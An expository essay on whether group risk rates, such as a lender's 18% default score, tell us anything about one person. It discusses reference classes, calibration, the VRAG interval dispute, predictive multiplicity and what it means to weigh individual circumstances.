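# Applying group statistics to one person, and showing that personal circumstances were weighed

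## How a group rate becomes a judgement about one person

Banks, hospitals and parole boards regularly have to act on something about a person that they cannot yet observe, such as whether a loan will be repaid or whether a tumour is malignant. One way to estimate it is with a predictive model, a procedure, usually statistical, that uses records of many past cases to work out how often an outcome occurred among people with given characteristics, and then produces a number for someone whose outcome is unknown. The share of people in a defined group who had the outcome is the *group rate*. Probability theorists have long asked what a group rate permits anyone to conclude about a single member of the group. People who receive an unfavourable decision often have a more practical question, which is whether anybody looked at their own situation at all.

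In an invented example, applicant A wants a loan, has two missed payments on file and uses 40% of the credit available. The lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers with that profile, and 180 of them defaulted, so A's *score* is 18%. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 15%, so it refuses A. But A missed both payments while in hospital for an illness that is now over, and the lender's data include nothing about hospitals or illnesses.

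### From past borrowers to a refusal

The lender first chooses an outcome. It cares about whether A will repay, but decision-makers cannot observe such a property directly and have to infer it, as Freiesleben, Meding and König point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). For old customers, the lender can look up who defaulted once it has chosen what counts as "default". Höltgen makes the same observation about rain forecasts in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), where somebody has to decide how much rain still counts as none. Under a strict definition, a borrower who falls four months behind after an operation and then clears the whole debt is a defaulter. The lender therefore knows which of the 1,000 met its definition, and it assumes that meeting the definition is what it should worry about in A's case too.

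Next the lender chooses features, the measured facts it will use to predict. This step hurts A the most. Höltgen calls the result an abstraction, because any situation contains far more information than a forecaster can use, and every prediction depends on choosing some of it. This lender uses the number of missed payments and the share of credit in use, but not the reasons for the missed payments. Borrowers who missed two payments because they forgot, lost a job or were in hospital are therefore all recorded as "2". The lender knows that the 1,000 match A on these two features, and it assumes that their other differences from A do not matter, or at least that it has no usable knowledge of them.

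The next step is the model, which in A's case is little more than a table where you find A's row and read off the share. Real models have many more features, which leaves few people in each row, so modellers usually fit an equation that also uses data from neighbouring rows. Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, describe both options for an instrument that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. An assessor can quote the reoffending rate in the new offender's own category, or a smoothed value that draws on the other categories through the assumptions of a model. The smoothed value is still an estimate for everyone with those characteristics, though it may look more personal. In medicine, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a patient's estimated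 risk is the probability of the event in the subgroup with the same predictor values.

The rate itself is also uncertain. Imrey and Dawid discuss a category of 116 offenders, of whom 35% reoffended, and warn that another 116 would very likely give a different figure. With 1,000 borrowers the margin of error is smaller. The usual 95% interval around 18% runs from about 15.6% to 20.4%, so the lender can be fairly confident that the rate for borrowers like A is above its limit. That confidence applies only to the group as a whole, and it assumes that new borrowers behave like old ones.

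Scoring A is the quickest step. Someone, or more likely software, enters "2" and "40%" and gets 18%. The lender learns nothing about A beyond what was already on the application, and treats A as one more borrower of the same kind.

The *threshold* comes last. It is the score at which the decision changes from approval to refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues describe it as the amount of "inductive risk" the decision-maker accepts, the risk of acting on a prediction that turns out false, and they regard setting it as an ethical decision. It is often a commercial one as well. Suppose that each repaid loan earns the lender £300 and each default costs it £1,700. The break-even default rate is then 15%, because a hundred loans would earn £25,500 and lose £25,500. Lending to all 1,000 people with A's profile would have earned £246,000 on the 820 who repaid and lost £306,000 on the 180 who did not.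 On those figures it makes sense to refuse everyone with the profile, but that also turns away the 820 who would have repaid, probably including A by the lender's own estimate.

### The inference and what it assumes

Logicians call the pattern behind the 18% a statistical syllogism:

- A share *x* of the *F*s are *G*.
- This person is an *F*.
- So this person is *G* with probability *x*.

Here *F* is "borrower with two missed payments who uses 40% of available credit", *G* is "defaults", and *x* is 0.18. The class *F* is called the *reference class*, the group whose rate the decision-maker uses to judge one person. Unlike a valid deductive argument, this one can fail when a premise is added, even if the original premises are still true. For example, the original conclusion no longer follows if we add the premise that the person missed both payments while in hospital.

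Everyone belongs to many reference classes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of an insurer that asks a client only for his age and so computes the risk for people born in the same year. If the insurer had instead classed him as a man, it would have computed a different risk. The most quoted medical example is Angelina Jolie's. She wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk differs for each woman. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, traces the figure to the website of a genetics company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. In Höltgen's terms, the doctors chose to describe her as a woman with the mutation and then basically used a look-up table.

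Dawid distinguishes two accounts of when it is reasonable to apply a group rate to a new person. Someone who thinks of probability as long-run frequency must assume that the new case is identical to the old ones in all relevant characteristics, which is hard to justify for human beings. Someone who thinks of probability as a reasonable degree of belief needs only *exchangeability*, which means having no sufficient reason to tell the cases apart. An examiner who knows that students differ in ability can still apply the overall failure rate to a student named Karl, provided the examiner does not know which students are the able ones. If the examiner learns that Karl is particularly bright, the examiner can no longer use the rate for him, though it remains true of the class.

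Before A explains the missed payments, the lender is in the same position as the examiner who knows nothing about Karl. Imrey and Dawid allow a group estimate for new members "for whom no further relevant information is known", so whether the lender can still rely on the group rate after the explanation depends on whether A's hospital stay is relevant. A recovered patient may be as reliable as any other borrower, or may have left hospital with debts and no job. The hospital stay is therefore a reason to ask whether 18% still fits A, but the lender can't get a better number from it alone.

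### Why a correct rate leaves the members' risks open

The lender can at least check its scores against what happened. The scores are *calibrated* if they agree with outcomes: of the people to whom the model gives 18%, about 18% default. Höltgen's definition is more general and very simple. For a set of predictions *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and outcomes *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, where *y* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, the predictions are calibrated when

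*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ = *y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ.

If the lender gives each of 1,000 people a score of 18%, the left side comes to 180, and the scores are calibrated on that set if 180 people default. Calibrated scores let the lender work out how many people will default, but not which ones. Höltgen adds that this knowledge is useful only to someone who cares equally about each event. A lender with a thousand loans of similar size is roughly in that position, but A, who has only one application, is not.

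A forecaster can also achieve calibration without giving useful forecasts. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Another has a crystal ball, announces 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated in the simple sense, but only the second helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. Barreñada and colleagues make the corresponding point about patients, that agreement between predicted risks and observed proportions in groups does not show how uncertain the estimate for one patient is.

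There is a piece of arithmetic behind this. Suppose that each member *i* of a group has a risk *R*ᵢ of their own. Then, as Imrey and Dawid note, the risk of the group is simply the average:

*R*(group) = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*.

An average default risk of 18% can describe very different groups. All 1,000 borrowers might have a risk of exactly 18%. Or 900 might have a risk of 10% and the other 100 a risk of 90%. Or 180 might have been certain to default and the other 820 certain to repay. The lender observes only one outcome per borrower and should expect 180 defaults in all three cases, so the outcomes don't show which case is true. A larger sample would make the average more precise but still wouldn't show how risk varies between borrowers. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models of how long it takes until an event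 occurs. It finds that the data identify a summary of differing individuals, which matches no one's intrinsic risk "except in degenerate cases".

For this reason Imrey and Dawid separate *individualized* risk, the rate among people who share the person's recorded characteristics, from *individual* risk, the probability that would belong to this person alone. A's 18% is an individualized risk. Whether individual risk exists is in dispute, and Barreñada and colleagues say that it does not. Recording more facts moves the reference class closer to the person, but the new rates still have to average out to the old one. If the lender began to record hospital stays and found that borrowers with A's profile who had missed payments because of one defaulted less than 18% of the time, the other borrowers with that profile would default more than 18% of the time.

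### Group to individual

In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (2014), Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin call the step from the 1,000 to A "G2i". They find it wherever an expert appears in court, since "scientists generalize while courts particularize". They propose that judges distinguish framework evidence, which describes a general finding, from diagnostic evidence, which addresses whether the case at hand is an instance of it. In their example, a 38-year-old patient with breast cancer sues her doctor for failing to recommend a mammogram. One expert gives framework evidence, testifying that research puts the best age for the test between 40 and 50. Another, who has seen hundreds of patients, some with similar histories, gives diagnostic evidence that this patient should have heard about the test at 35. A court may accept the framework evidence and still find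 no sound way to apply it to the patient.

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses can say a good deal about what makes identifications go wrong, such as the presence of a weapon, but Faigman and colleagues report that almost all of them refuse to say whether a given witness was right, even as a percentage. Psychiatrists can't refuse to judge individual cases. Fisher, Faigman and Appelbaum (2015) observe in *Toward a Jurisprudence of Psychiatric Evidence* that psychiatrists diagnose and treat individuals on the basis of aggregate data every day. The lender likewise has to tell A yes or no, so it uses the 18% both as a fact about the group (framework) and as a judgement about A (diagnosis).

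Opinion divides roughly three ways on whether a group rate may be used to judge one person. One view is that a group rate cannot settle anyone's individual risk, because the same person also belongs to other reference classes that give different numbers. Defenders of scoring answer that tested group rates are still the best available guide to a single case. Others hold that the decision-maker owes it to each person to consider whether they are an exception, someone for whom a rule that works well on average gives the wrong result.

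### What "taken into account" can mean

Suppose A writes to the lender about the hospital stay, and the lender refuses again, saying it has taken the circumstances into account. This can mean at least four different things.

It may mean that someone recorded the circumstance. In the UK, the *Consumer Credit Act 1974* lets a person who disputes an entry require a credit reference agency to add a notice of correction of up to 200 words. Experian's *Notice of correction*, the agency's guidance for consumers, suggests such a notice for people who missed payments because of ill health, as A did. According to Experian, lenders who check the file will see the notice and should take it into account, but it doesn't change the credit score and may not change the outcome. Hardship doesn't remove the original entry either. In *Credit*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection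 regulator, discusses a borrower who lost a job and stopped paying a credit card. It says the default can probably stay on file because it is accurate.

The circumstance may instead have been an input to the model. If the lender's data had included hospital stays, A's score might have been 16%, which would still have led to a refusal. The stay would have affected the score but not the decision, and its effect on the score would reflect how hospital stays in general were associated with default among past borrowers.

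A circumstance may also change the result. Fannie Mae, which sets standards for many American mortgages, allows shorter waiting periods after serious credit trouble if the borrower can show extenuating circumstances, meaning nonrecurring events beyond the borrower's control that cause a sudden, significant and prolonged fall in income or a catastrophic rise in financial obligations. If such circumstances contributed to a bad credit record, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lets the lender assess the loan by hand instead of relying on the automated recommendation. A's illness was plainly beyond A's control, but two missed payments might not be enough to show a "prolonged" fall in income.

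Finally, someone may have considered the circumstance and found it insufficient. A loan officer reads A's letter and accepts that the illness explains the missed payments, but refuses the loan because A's income has not recovered. On paper, this is hard to tell from a refusal by an officer who never opened the letter. The ICO tells refused applicants that they can ask for the main reason and a review, but that the lender may refuse them again.

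A circumstance was *weighed* if it reached the decision-maker, the decision-maker judged its bearing on this case, and it could have changed the result. Recording the circumstance ensures at most that it reached the decision-maker. The result need not change, or every refusal would prove neglect. An officer who considers the circumstance and still refuses has weighed it, as long as the officer had the authority to approve. A clerk who reads the letter with sympathy but may not depart from the score has not. A changed result is also not enough to show weighing, since an automatic deduction for any hospital stay can change a decision without anyone thinking about this particular stay. When a model takes the circumstance as an input, it applies an average effect of hospital stays, and people who disagree about group rates will disagree about whether that amounts to judging A's stay.

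The law sometimes explicitly requires consideration of individual circumstances. The American Regulation B, as published on eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires a creditor that uses credit history to consider, on request, information suggesting that the history misrepresents the applicant. What courts and regulators accept as proof that the creditor did so is a separate question. A lender that relies on a model will usually turn to an explanation of the model's output. Many legal and ethical scholars think such explanations can give A real grounds for a challenge, because they show which recorded features produced the 18% and let A object to their role. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard explanations show at most that the model makes errors on some profiles close to A's, and that reversing the decision requires a different kind of evidence, such as a fact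 about A that the model never used.

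## The view that a group rate cannot settle one person's risk

The psychologist Gordon Allport made the sceptics' central complaint in *The Use of Personal Documents in Psychological Science* (1942). If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport wrote, it does not follow that this particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He will either reoffend or not, and the causes that decide it lie in his own life. Someone who knew all those causes could predict perfectly what he would do without using the 80% figure.

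Allport relies here on determinism, the idea that existing causes already fix the outcome, but his objection doesn't need it and looks weaker with it. Causes presumably fix how a tossed coin lands too, yet offering even odds on the toss is not a fallacy. Without determinism, the objection is that the 80% is a count of what happened to other people. It doesn't show that those people were alike in the respects that matter, or that this young man resembles them in those respects, so applying the rate to him requires a further premise. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who defended statistical prediction, answered that people who ignore such rates make more mistakes than people who use them, which may well be true but doesn't supply that premise.

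For applicant A, that premise is the lender's assumption that the 1,000 past borrowers differ from A in no way that matters.

### One person, many reference classes

Another difficulty is that the lender has more than one group rate to choose from. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, quotes the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that every individual thing has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. If the classes have different rates, one person has many different risks, which is known as the reference class problem. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who held that probability makes sense only for long sequences of events, thought it "total nonsense" to pick out one of these values as the person's own risk.

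The lender's records alone can create this problem for A. Suppose they also show that A rents and has held the same job for six years. Of the 1,000 borrowers with A's payment profile, 400 rent, and 100 of those (25%) defaulted. Of the same 1,000, 700 have been in their jobs for at least five years, and 91 of those (13%) defaulted. Both rates are correct, as is the 18% rate for the whole group. If the lender's threshold is 15%, it refuses A when it uses the rate for renters but approves A when it uses the rate for people who have been in their jobs for at least five years.

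The lender could try to solve this by combining the facts and using the narrowest class on record, but it is hard to say when to stop adding facts. If the lender adds A's age and region, perhaps 12 borrowers still match, one of whom defaulted. The default rate is now 8%, but its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 35%, which is too wide to show whether the rate is above or below the lender's threshold of 15%. After a few more facts, A is the only person in the class, and there is no repayment record to use because A hasn't had the loan yet. Narrowing the class makes it more like A but its rate less certain, and statistics alone doesn't determine the right compromise. Replacing the table with an equation doesn't help much, since somebody still has to choose which features go into it.

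Stern, a physician, collected evidence that the choice of reference class often makes a large difference in practice. The main evidence is a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, to the same 11,320 patients. The models were similarly calibrated and similarly good at separating patients who died from patients who lived. Their estimates differed by only one percentage point on average, so a hospital that wanted to forecast its total deaths could have used either. For 19.1% of patients, however, the two estimates were between 10 and 20 points apart, and for another 19.8% they were more than 20 points apart. APACHE II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, but they share only three: coma, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and the oxygen pressure in the blood, so in effect each model puts the patient in a different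 reference class.

Better modelling would not necessarily make the numbers agree, and Stern shows why with a counting example. Three of six patients will have a bad outcome. A method sorts the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the outcome, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom has it. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to form such a high-risk group, by choosing two of the three patients who will have the outcome and one of the three who won't. All nine methods are equally well calibrated and separate the patients equally well. Yet no patient is in the same group under all nine, and each patient who will have the outcome counts as low-risk under three of them. So the usual tests of a model cannot identify one correct way of dividing people up. The example doesn't show how often equally good methods disagree like this in real data, since a real model has to form its groups from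 facts recorded beforehand.

Stern concludes that a risk factor may be a property of the patient, but "risk is in the eye of the beholder". The narrower practical recommendation is that such disagreement weakens the case for using the estimates to treat individual patients, but not the economic case for using them to allocate resources.

### Starting from groups and starting from individuals

The trouble may come from starting with groups at all. Dawid tests this by sorting theories of probability by what they take a probability to be about. Some theories start with groups and define a probability as a share of a finite population, or as the limit that a share approaches in an endless run of repetitions. Others start with the single case and define a probability as the odds at which a particular person would bet, a tendency in the situation itself (as arsenic has a tendency to kill), or the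 degree to which the evidence supports a conclusion.

If we start with group rates, the reference class problem arises again even in simple cases. Suppose the examiner in the earlier example now has results for many students on many papers and wants to estimate Karl's risk of failing Statistics. The examiner could reasonably use either Karl's failure rate on his other papers or the other students' failure rate in Statistics. These rates will usually differ, and neither reflects everything the examiner knows.

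Dawid thinks that even Karl's failure rate over unlimited attempts at Statistics may not be his individual risk of failing. Each failure might dent Karl's confidence and make the next more likely. Dawid models this with an urn that holds one red ball and one green ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of red draws settles down in the long run, but it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending largely on luck in the early draws. Before the first draw, however, the sensible probability of red is one half. Karl's long-run failure rate would likewise depend partly on how his first few attempts happened to go, so it's odd to treat it as a risk he already had before the first one. Dawid sees the same difficulty in criminal careers, where a new offence may make further offences more likely. Something similar could easily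 be true of borrowers, since a default makes later credit more expensive.

The group-first approach might still work if the rate among people who match a person settled on a stable value as we added facts about that person. Dawid calls this value "deep" risk, but sees no clear reason to expect the rate to settle and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to get, because the matching group shrinks until only the person is left.

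So Dawid turns the question round and starts with individuals. Let a forecaster assign each case a probability by any method at all, provided the method uses only a stated body of information, the *information base*. Then require the forecasts to agree with outcomes overall, and also within every subset of cases that someone could pick out using that same information. A weather forecaster must be calibrated, for instance, on the Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid calls forecasts that pass every such test *valid* relative to the information base. This turns out to be a very demanding standard. If two forecasters issue probabilities *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ for case *k*, and both are valid relative to the same information, then

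*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ → 0 as *k* grows.

They must agree about individual cases, even though the only requirement was about group frequencies. This is probably the closest anyone has come to justifying the idea that a person has a single true risk.

The agreement holds only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the probabilities of any finite number of people, A included, and still pass every test. The theorem therefore doesn't determine any particular person's probability. The valid probabilities are also typically not computable. Dawid notes that no method can guarantee valid forecasts however the future turns out. For any forecasting rule, it could rain on every day when the rule gives rain a probability below 50% and on no other day. The rule would then fail badly on at least one of these two sets of days.

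Most important for A, the valid probabilities depend on the information base. Forecasters with different information bases will generally reach different valid probabilities without either being mistaken. If a forecaster knows only an offender's category on a nine-category scale, the valid forecast is the reoffending rate in that category. Likewise, 18% is the right figure for A if the lender knows only about A's missed payments and credit use. Once the lender reads about the hospital stay, it has a richer information base, and Dawid says that people with access to deeper information should use it.

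Höltgen makes a related point about gambling, where probabilities look most objective. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos. The standard odds were right for players who ignored the motion of the wheel and ball.

Dawid doesn't want to abandon risk assessment. For a prisoner up for parole, he would state the odds at which he would bet on a violent act and ask people to judge those odds by his record on other cases. He wouldn't let anyone judge them by comparison with objective individual risks, because "there are no such things". He also accepts that a court may want assessors to use only a few simple characteristics, which a statute could list, since it is easier to make valid forecasts from limited information. A person might then appeal on the ground that the assessor left out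 relevant information specific to the case, but would have to make a good case for this. A's letter about the hospital is an appeal of roughly this kind.

### The dispute over margins of error

Other sceptics have tried to measure how little a group rate reveals about one person. The best known attempt concerns the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), the nine-category scale for violent offenders from the previous section. In *Authors' reply*, a response to critics of their work on the scale, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) point out that courts and clinicians use such instruments for "life-and-death decisions about individuals" and argue that the instruments are hardly precise at all in individual cases. For the category of 116 offenders of whom 35% reoffended, they give a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.44 for the group and 0.03 to 0.91 for "individuals". The second interval is so wide that an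 assessor who accepts it can say almost nothing about a particular offender's risk.

Both intervals come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If *n* is the number of people observed, *p* is the share of them who reoffended, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 116 this gives 0.27 and 0.44. To get an interval for an individual, Hart and colleagues kept *p* at 0.35 and set *n* to 1. Since *z*² is about 3.84, the calculation goes as follows:

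- The middle term is 0.35 + 1.92 = 2.27.
- The term after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.2275 + 0.9604) = 2.14.
- The divisor is 1 + 3.84 = 4.84.
- The lower end is (2.27 − 2.14) / 4.84 = 0.03, and the upper end is (2.27 + 2.14) / 4.84 = 0.91.

The same move would put applicant A's risk of default somewhere between 1% and 86%.

Imrey and Dawid reply that the second interval is meaningless. In Wilson's formula, *n* is the number of people with observed outcomes. If there is only one such person, the observed share must be 0 or 1, so it can't be 0.35. The formula also relies on an approximation that fails in tiny samples. Suppose the true risk is 20% and we observe one person. The formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.79 if he doesn't reoffend and from 0.21 to 1 if he does. Only the first interval contains the true risk, and he has an 80% chance of not reoffending, so the supposed 95% interval is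 right only 80% of the time.

Their strongest objection is that, whatever the value of *n*, the formula estimates the rate in the group from which the sample came, not an individual's risk. With *n* set to 1, it describes at best how little we would know about the group if we had seen only one member, and the developers of the VRAG had seen 116 in this category alone. The resulting interval is between 79 and 89 points wide whatever the observed rate, and a larger study would not narrow it. Imrey and Dawid imagine a study of 100,000 offenders, 13% of whom reoffend. The proper interval for the group is 12.8% to 13.2%, but the "individual" one would still run from 0 to 84%.

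I think a card game brings out the confusion best.

 

Dawid discusses an example from Hart and colleagues in which a player is dealt one card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond. Hart and colleagues put the player's chance of winning at 75%, with an interval from 12% to 99%. The chance is exactly 75%, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds. The player doesn't know whether this deal will win, but an interval around the 75% is the wrong way to express that.

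Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, makes the practical case against Hart and colleagues with a story about two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies. They bet on whether the next penny from a given jar was minted in Denver. After 618 draws, their results exactly match the VRAG figures in every category. It would be foolish for either sister to say that she knew next to nothing about the next penny, and Mossman thinks it equally foolish to say so about the next offender.

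The comparison supports scoring less well than it first appears to. Somebody mixes each jar and draws blind, so the sisters have no reason to tell one penny from another. Borrowers are not drawn at random, and a loan officer often knows something about the one who has applied. Mossman's story also contains a small reference class problem, because only one sister, Kathy, has heard that Denver pennies became rarer over the years. After the same 111 draws from the fourth jar, Mary values a ticket that pays a dollar for a Denver penny at 17 cents, and Kathy would gladly buy it at that price. Mossman accepts that each sister's probability is therefore a degree of belief, not a property of the jar.

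The sceptics are right only that one outcome per person cannot show how risk varies within a group, as was the case with A's 1,000 borrowers. Imrey and Dawid show that groups with different spreads of risk can match in the probability of every possible result, not only in the expected total. Suppose everybody in one population has a 60% risk of reoffending, while in another 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. In either population, two people drawn at random will both reoffend with probability 0.36, exactly one will with probability 0.48, and neither will with probability 0.16. The probabilities match for samples of any size. The right criticism of an "individual" interval is therefore that no such interval, wide or narrow, can be calculated from these data.

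We could tell the populations apart by observing each person repeatedly. If we watched ten people over five periods each, those with fixed fates would do the same thing every time, while most of those with a 60% risk would vary from one period to another. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures and estimate a patient's risk from the patient's own history. Nobody can or should do it with violent crime, and a lender can't make A the same loan five times under the same conditions. Imrey and Dawid therefore object to phrases like "her risk", which assign to the offender a number that describes the reference group.

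The sceptics therefore have a sound point about meaning, but it gives them no reason to prefer a human assessor's judgement. Imrey and Dawid observe that if we needed a tight interval for one person's own risk before acting, we would have to abandon every kind of risk assessment, including clinical judgement. They also reject the complaint that the VRAG distinguishes only three levels of risk even among groups. By the same test, a model that uses the trend across all nine categories distinguishes five levels, and larger samples would make the distinctions clearer.

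### How far equally good models disagree

When Stern wrote, the disagreement between valid models had no settled name. Researchers now call it *predictive multiplicity*: models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about the same person. They often study it by collecting every model whose error rate lies within a small margin of the best one. If *L*(*h*) is the error rate of model *h* and *ε* is the margin, the collection contains each model for which

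*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(best) + *ε*.

This is the *Rashomon set*, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. The set's size depends on which kinds of model the researchers consider.

Barreñada and colleagues studied how much one patient's estimated risk of ovarian cancer depends on choices that the patient never sees. They set aside 100 real patients from a hospital in Leuven as a fixed test group and used the hospital's other records to generate a large synthetic population for training. Then they varied the modelling in 33 ways, for example by replacing a regression with a collection of decision trees. They varied the data in 6 ways, such as the definition of tumour size and the treatment of missing values, and took training patients from 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. This gave 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. They drew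 100 random training samples for each scenario, which produced 59,400 models and therefore 59,400 estimates for each test patient. They repeated this with training samples of different sizes.

The spread for one patient was the width of the range left after discarding the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the estimates. When only the random sample changed, this 95% range averaged 0.22 with 400 training cases and 0.04 with 10,000, so more data nearly eliminated that source of variation. When every source of variation was present, the range still averaged 0.39 with 10,000 cases. For one patient it was 0.99, which means that the choice of model could move her from almost no risk to near certainty. Meanwhile, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients with cancer above patients without it stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 on average, where 1 is perfect, so overall performance did not reveal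 how much the estimates for individual patients varied.

These figures shouldn't all count as disagreement between equally suitable models, because part of the 0.39 comes from differences between hospitals, and a Leuven doctor would have some reason to prefer a model trained on Leuven patients. But hospitals do use models from elsewhere. All 594 scenarios used the same six predictors, whereas the two intensive care models that Stern discusses had few in common, so a comparison that also varied the predictors might have found a wider spread. Barreñada and colleagues think that benefit to patients as a whole is enough to justify using a model to inform a decision, but that the model should not dictate it.

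Recidivism prediction is a milder case. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used for more than 15 years. They trained possible replacements on its 43 features, using records of past releases, and gathered 78 scoring systems with nearly the same accuracy and similar differences in error rates between demographic groups. Then they applied all 78 to the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random gave a random person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, even though the weights they gave to particular features varied a good deal.

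Systems with these error rates could have disagreed much more. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about someone, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person, and total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. Singh and Castillo derive a lower limit on average agreement from this. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the scoring systems from which their search began, the limit is 54%. Observed agreement was far higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. This high agreement is reassuring about arbitrariness but not about accuracy, since a prisoner whom all 78 systems place in the wrong class cannot point to any disagreement among them.

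The contrast between 91% agreement and an average range of 0.39 comes partly from the choice of measure, because a score can move a long way without crossing a threshold. Barreñada and colleagues also counted decisions, using 10% as the risk at which a doctor would refer a patient for specialised surgery. With 10,000 training cases, an average of 11% of models disagreed with the majority about a patient. Two of their models picked at random would therefore agree about a random patient somewhat less than 91% of the time, between 80% and 89% depending on how the disagreement was distributed.

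The rest of the difference probably reflects what each team allowed to vary. Singh and Castillo used one kind of model, one set of features, one definition of reoffending and one prison system. They also required that a worse value on any feature never lower the score. They suggest that this requirement, together with the limits on group differences, may have excluded many of the models that would have disagreed. They note that earlier studies, which required only that models be accurate, often found substantial multiplicity, including on data from COMPAS, an American recidivism tool. So their result doesn't show that models of recidivism naturally agree. A developer who fixes most of the choices in advance will see less disagreement, even though someone still had to make those choices.

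Even in the Catalan study, at least one system classified more than 500 of the people released in 2019 differently from the others. Most of these people had scores near the threshold, and Singh and Castillo propose giving each of them the lowest score that any of the systems produces. A's score is 18% against a threshold of 15%, so a lender's alternative models might well give different results for A. Whether that would justify reversing the refusal is a separate question.

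### Patterns across people and patterns within one person

So far the dispute has been about the level of someone's risk. Sceptics have a further argument about how risk changes. A model learns which differences between people go with different outcomes, and it is tempting to assume that the same relationship holds within each person as their circumstances change. It need not. Here are three invented borrowers over three months:

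| Borrower | Share of credit used each month | Days late with the loan payment |
|---|---|---|
| B | 10%, 20%, 30% | 3, 2, 1 |
| C | 40%, 50%, 60% | 6, 5, 4 |
| D | 70%, 80%, 90% | 9, 8, 7 |

Borrowers who use more of their credit pay later. On average, B uses 20% and pays 2 days late, C uses 50% and pays 5 days late, and D uses 80% and pays 8 days late. But each borrower pays sooner in the months when they use more credit, perhaps because all three draw on their cards to make the loan payment. A lender with only one month's data on each borrower would find the pattern across borrowers but could not see the opposite pattern within each one.

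Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus examined how serious this problem is in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018). Group statistics describe each person over time only if the process is *ergodic*, which roughly means that everyone follows the same pattern and that the pattern is stable over time. Human psychology is unlikely to meet that condition. The researchers compared variation between people with variation within each person over time, using six studies that had measured the same people repeatedly. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. A correlation across people could therefore be a poor guide to the correlation within any one of them.

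The 18% can still be the right default rate for borrowers with A's profile, and a lender that only wants to forecast its total losses can ignore this problem. The problem matters when someone uses the same data to explain A's position or advise A. The lender may know that borrowers who use less of their credit default less often, but it would need different evidence, about A or at least about borrowers followed over time, to tell A that using less credit would make A more likely to repay.

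## The view that tested group rates are the best guide to a single case

Defenders of scoring argue that people who decide by tested group rates make fewer mistakes than people who decide in other ways, so a lender that sets aside the 18% for A is probably replacing it with something worse. They can accept most of what the sceptics say, because this argument holds even if A's own risk isn't exactly 18%, or if A has no individual risk at all. The same reasoning can apply to a choice that comes up only once. Someone who needs an operation has good reason to prefer a procedure that kills 2% of patients to one that kills 20%, although they will either live or die.

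### Counted and uncounted experience

The usual alternative to a rate is the judgement of an experienced person who has looked at the whole case. Some doctors in the mid-twentieth century thought this was obviously better, because each patient is unique and so a statistician has nothing to count. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's 1952 reply. If the objection is true, Hill wrote, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". If no patient resembles another, a doctor can't learn anything from earlier patients either. In practice, doctors choose a treatment by what they have seen happen before, sometimes in only two or three cases, so they also rely on past frequencies but don't count them.

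Meehl took a similar view in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). "Clinical" prediction here means a specialist's informal judgement, and "statistical" prediction means a fixed procedure that uses the rates of past outcomes to turn data into a forecast. Meehl agreed with Allport that cases are unique. But when a clinician claims that a case is different from those in the table, Meehl proposed counting how often the clinician is right when saying so, and ignoring the claim if the table still does better. A loan officer who feels sure of A has presumably felt sure of other applicants, and the lender can look up how many of them repaid.

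The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that it is sometimes appropriate and just to generalise about groups, as insurers do when they set a driver's premium (*Profiling, Good and Bad*, Harvard Magazine, 2004). His stronger claim is that even what looks like individualized analysis of a person is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes" (quoted in Liu and Liang, 2020). Liu and Liang give the example of someone calling another person "sweetie", which we take as evidence that the two are a couple only because people mostly use the word that way.

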